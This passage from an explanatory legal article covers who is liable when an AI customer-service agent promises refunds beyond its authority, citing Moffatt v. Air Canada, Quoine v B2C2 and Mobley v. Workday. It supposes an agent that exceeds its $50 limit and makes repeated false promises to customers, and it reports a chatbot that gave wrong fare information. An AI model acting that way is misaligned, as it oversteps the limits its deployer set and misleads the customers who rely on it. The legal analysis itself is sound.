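The company can also approve a promise after it has been made, which lawyers call ratification. If a manager learns of the email and keeps the returned oven without objecting, a court may treat the company as having approved the promise. If the company doesn't intend to honour the promise, it should tell the customer promptly.

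Limiting what an agent can pay doesn't limit what it can promise. An agent that wrongly promised $400 to each of 200 customers in a day would create up to $80,000 of claims without making a payment. The company's software should hold any email that mentions more than $50 until a clerk has read it, and the limit should appear in the conversation. Mayer Brown recommends that an agent disclose that it is an AI and that the company name a person users can contact. Disclosure alone won't remove the agent's apparent authority, because a customer may reasonably assume that a company's AI agent can issue refunds.

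### What courts have decided

The closest legal decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerns a chatbot. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

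Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had carelessly given him false information and he had relied on it. The case therefore didn't test apparent authority, and a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts. Still, the decision suggests that the refunds company couldn't escape responsibility by blaming its agent or pointing to a policy page.

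In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on trades made by software that no one was watching. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's program made trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and the court held that Quoine had broken its contract by doing so. A party that makes a mistake can sometimes escape a contract if the other side knew about the mistake. The law does not treat a program as having knowledge, so the court considered what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program.

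That approach worked because the program followed fixed rules. A language model's developer doesn't choose each reply in advance, so a court would learn much less about a refund promise from what the developer knew. Courts may look instead at what the deployer knew about the agent's errors and whether it kept the agent running. A company whose audits show repeated false promises would then be in a weaker position than one facing its first false promise.

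Developers may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claimed that Workday's screening software had discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had handed it part of their hiring decisions. The court didn't decide whether the software discriminated, but its ruling shows that a developer whose product makes decisions for customers can't rely on being treated as only a supplier of tools.

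Since January 2026, a Californian law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault. Under the EU's new rules on defective products, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, software makers can be liable without proof of carelessness. These rules deal with harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help the refunds company recover a wrong $50 payment.

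The customer with the oven would normally claim against the refunds company, because that is the company she dealt with. The company could then try to recover the money from the developer under their contract. It would have a better chance if the contract prohibited promises above $50 and the logs showed that the agent made one anyway. If the company had given the agent an email tool with no limit on promises, it would probably bear the loss itself.
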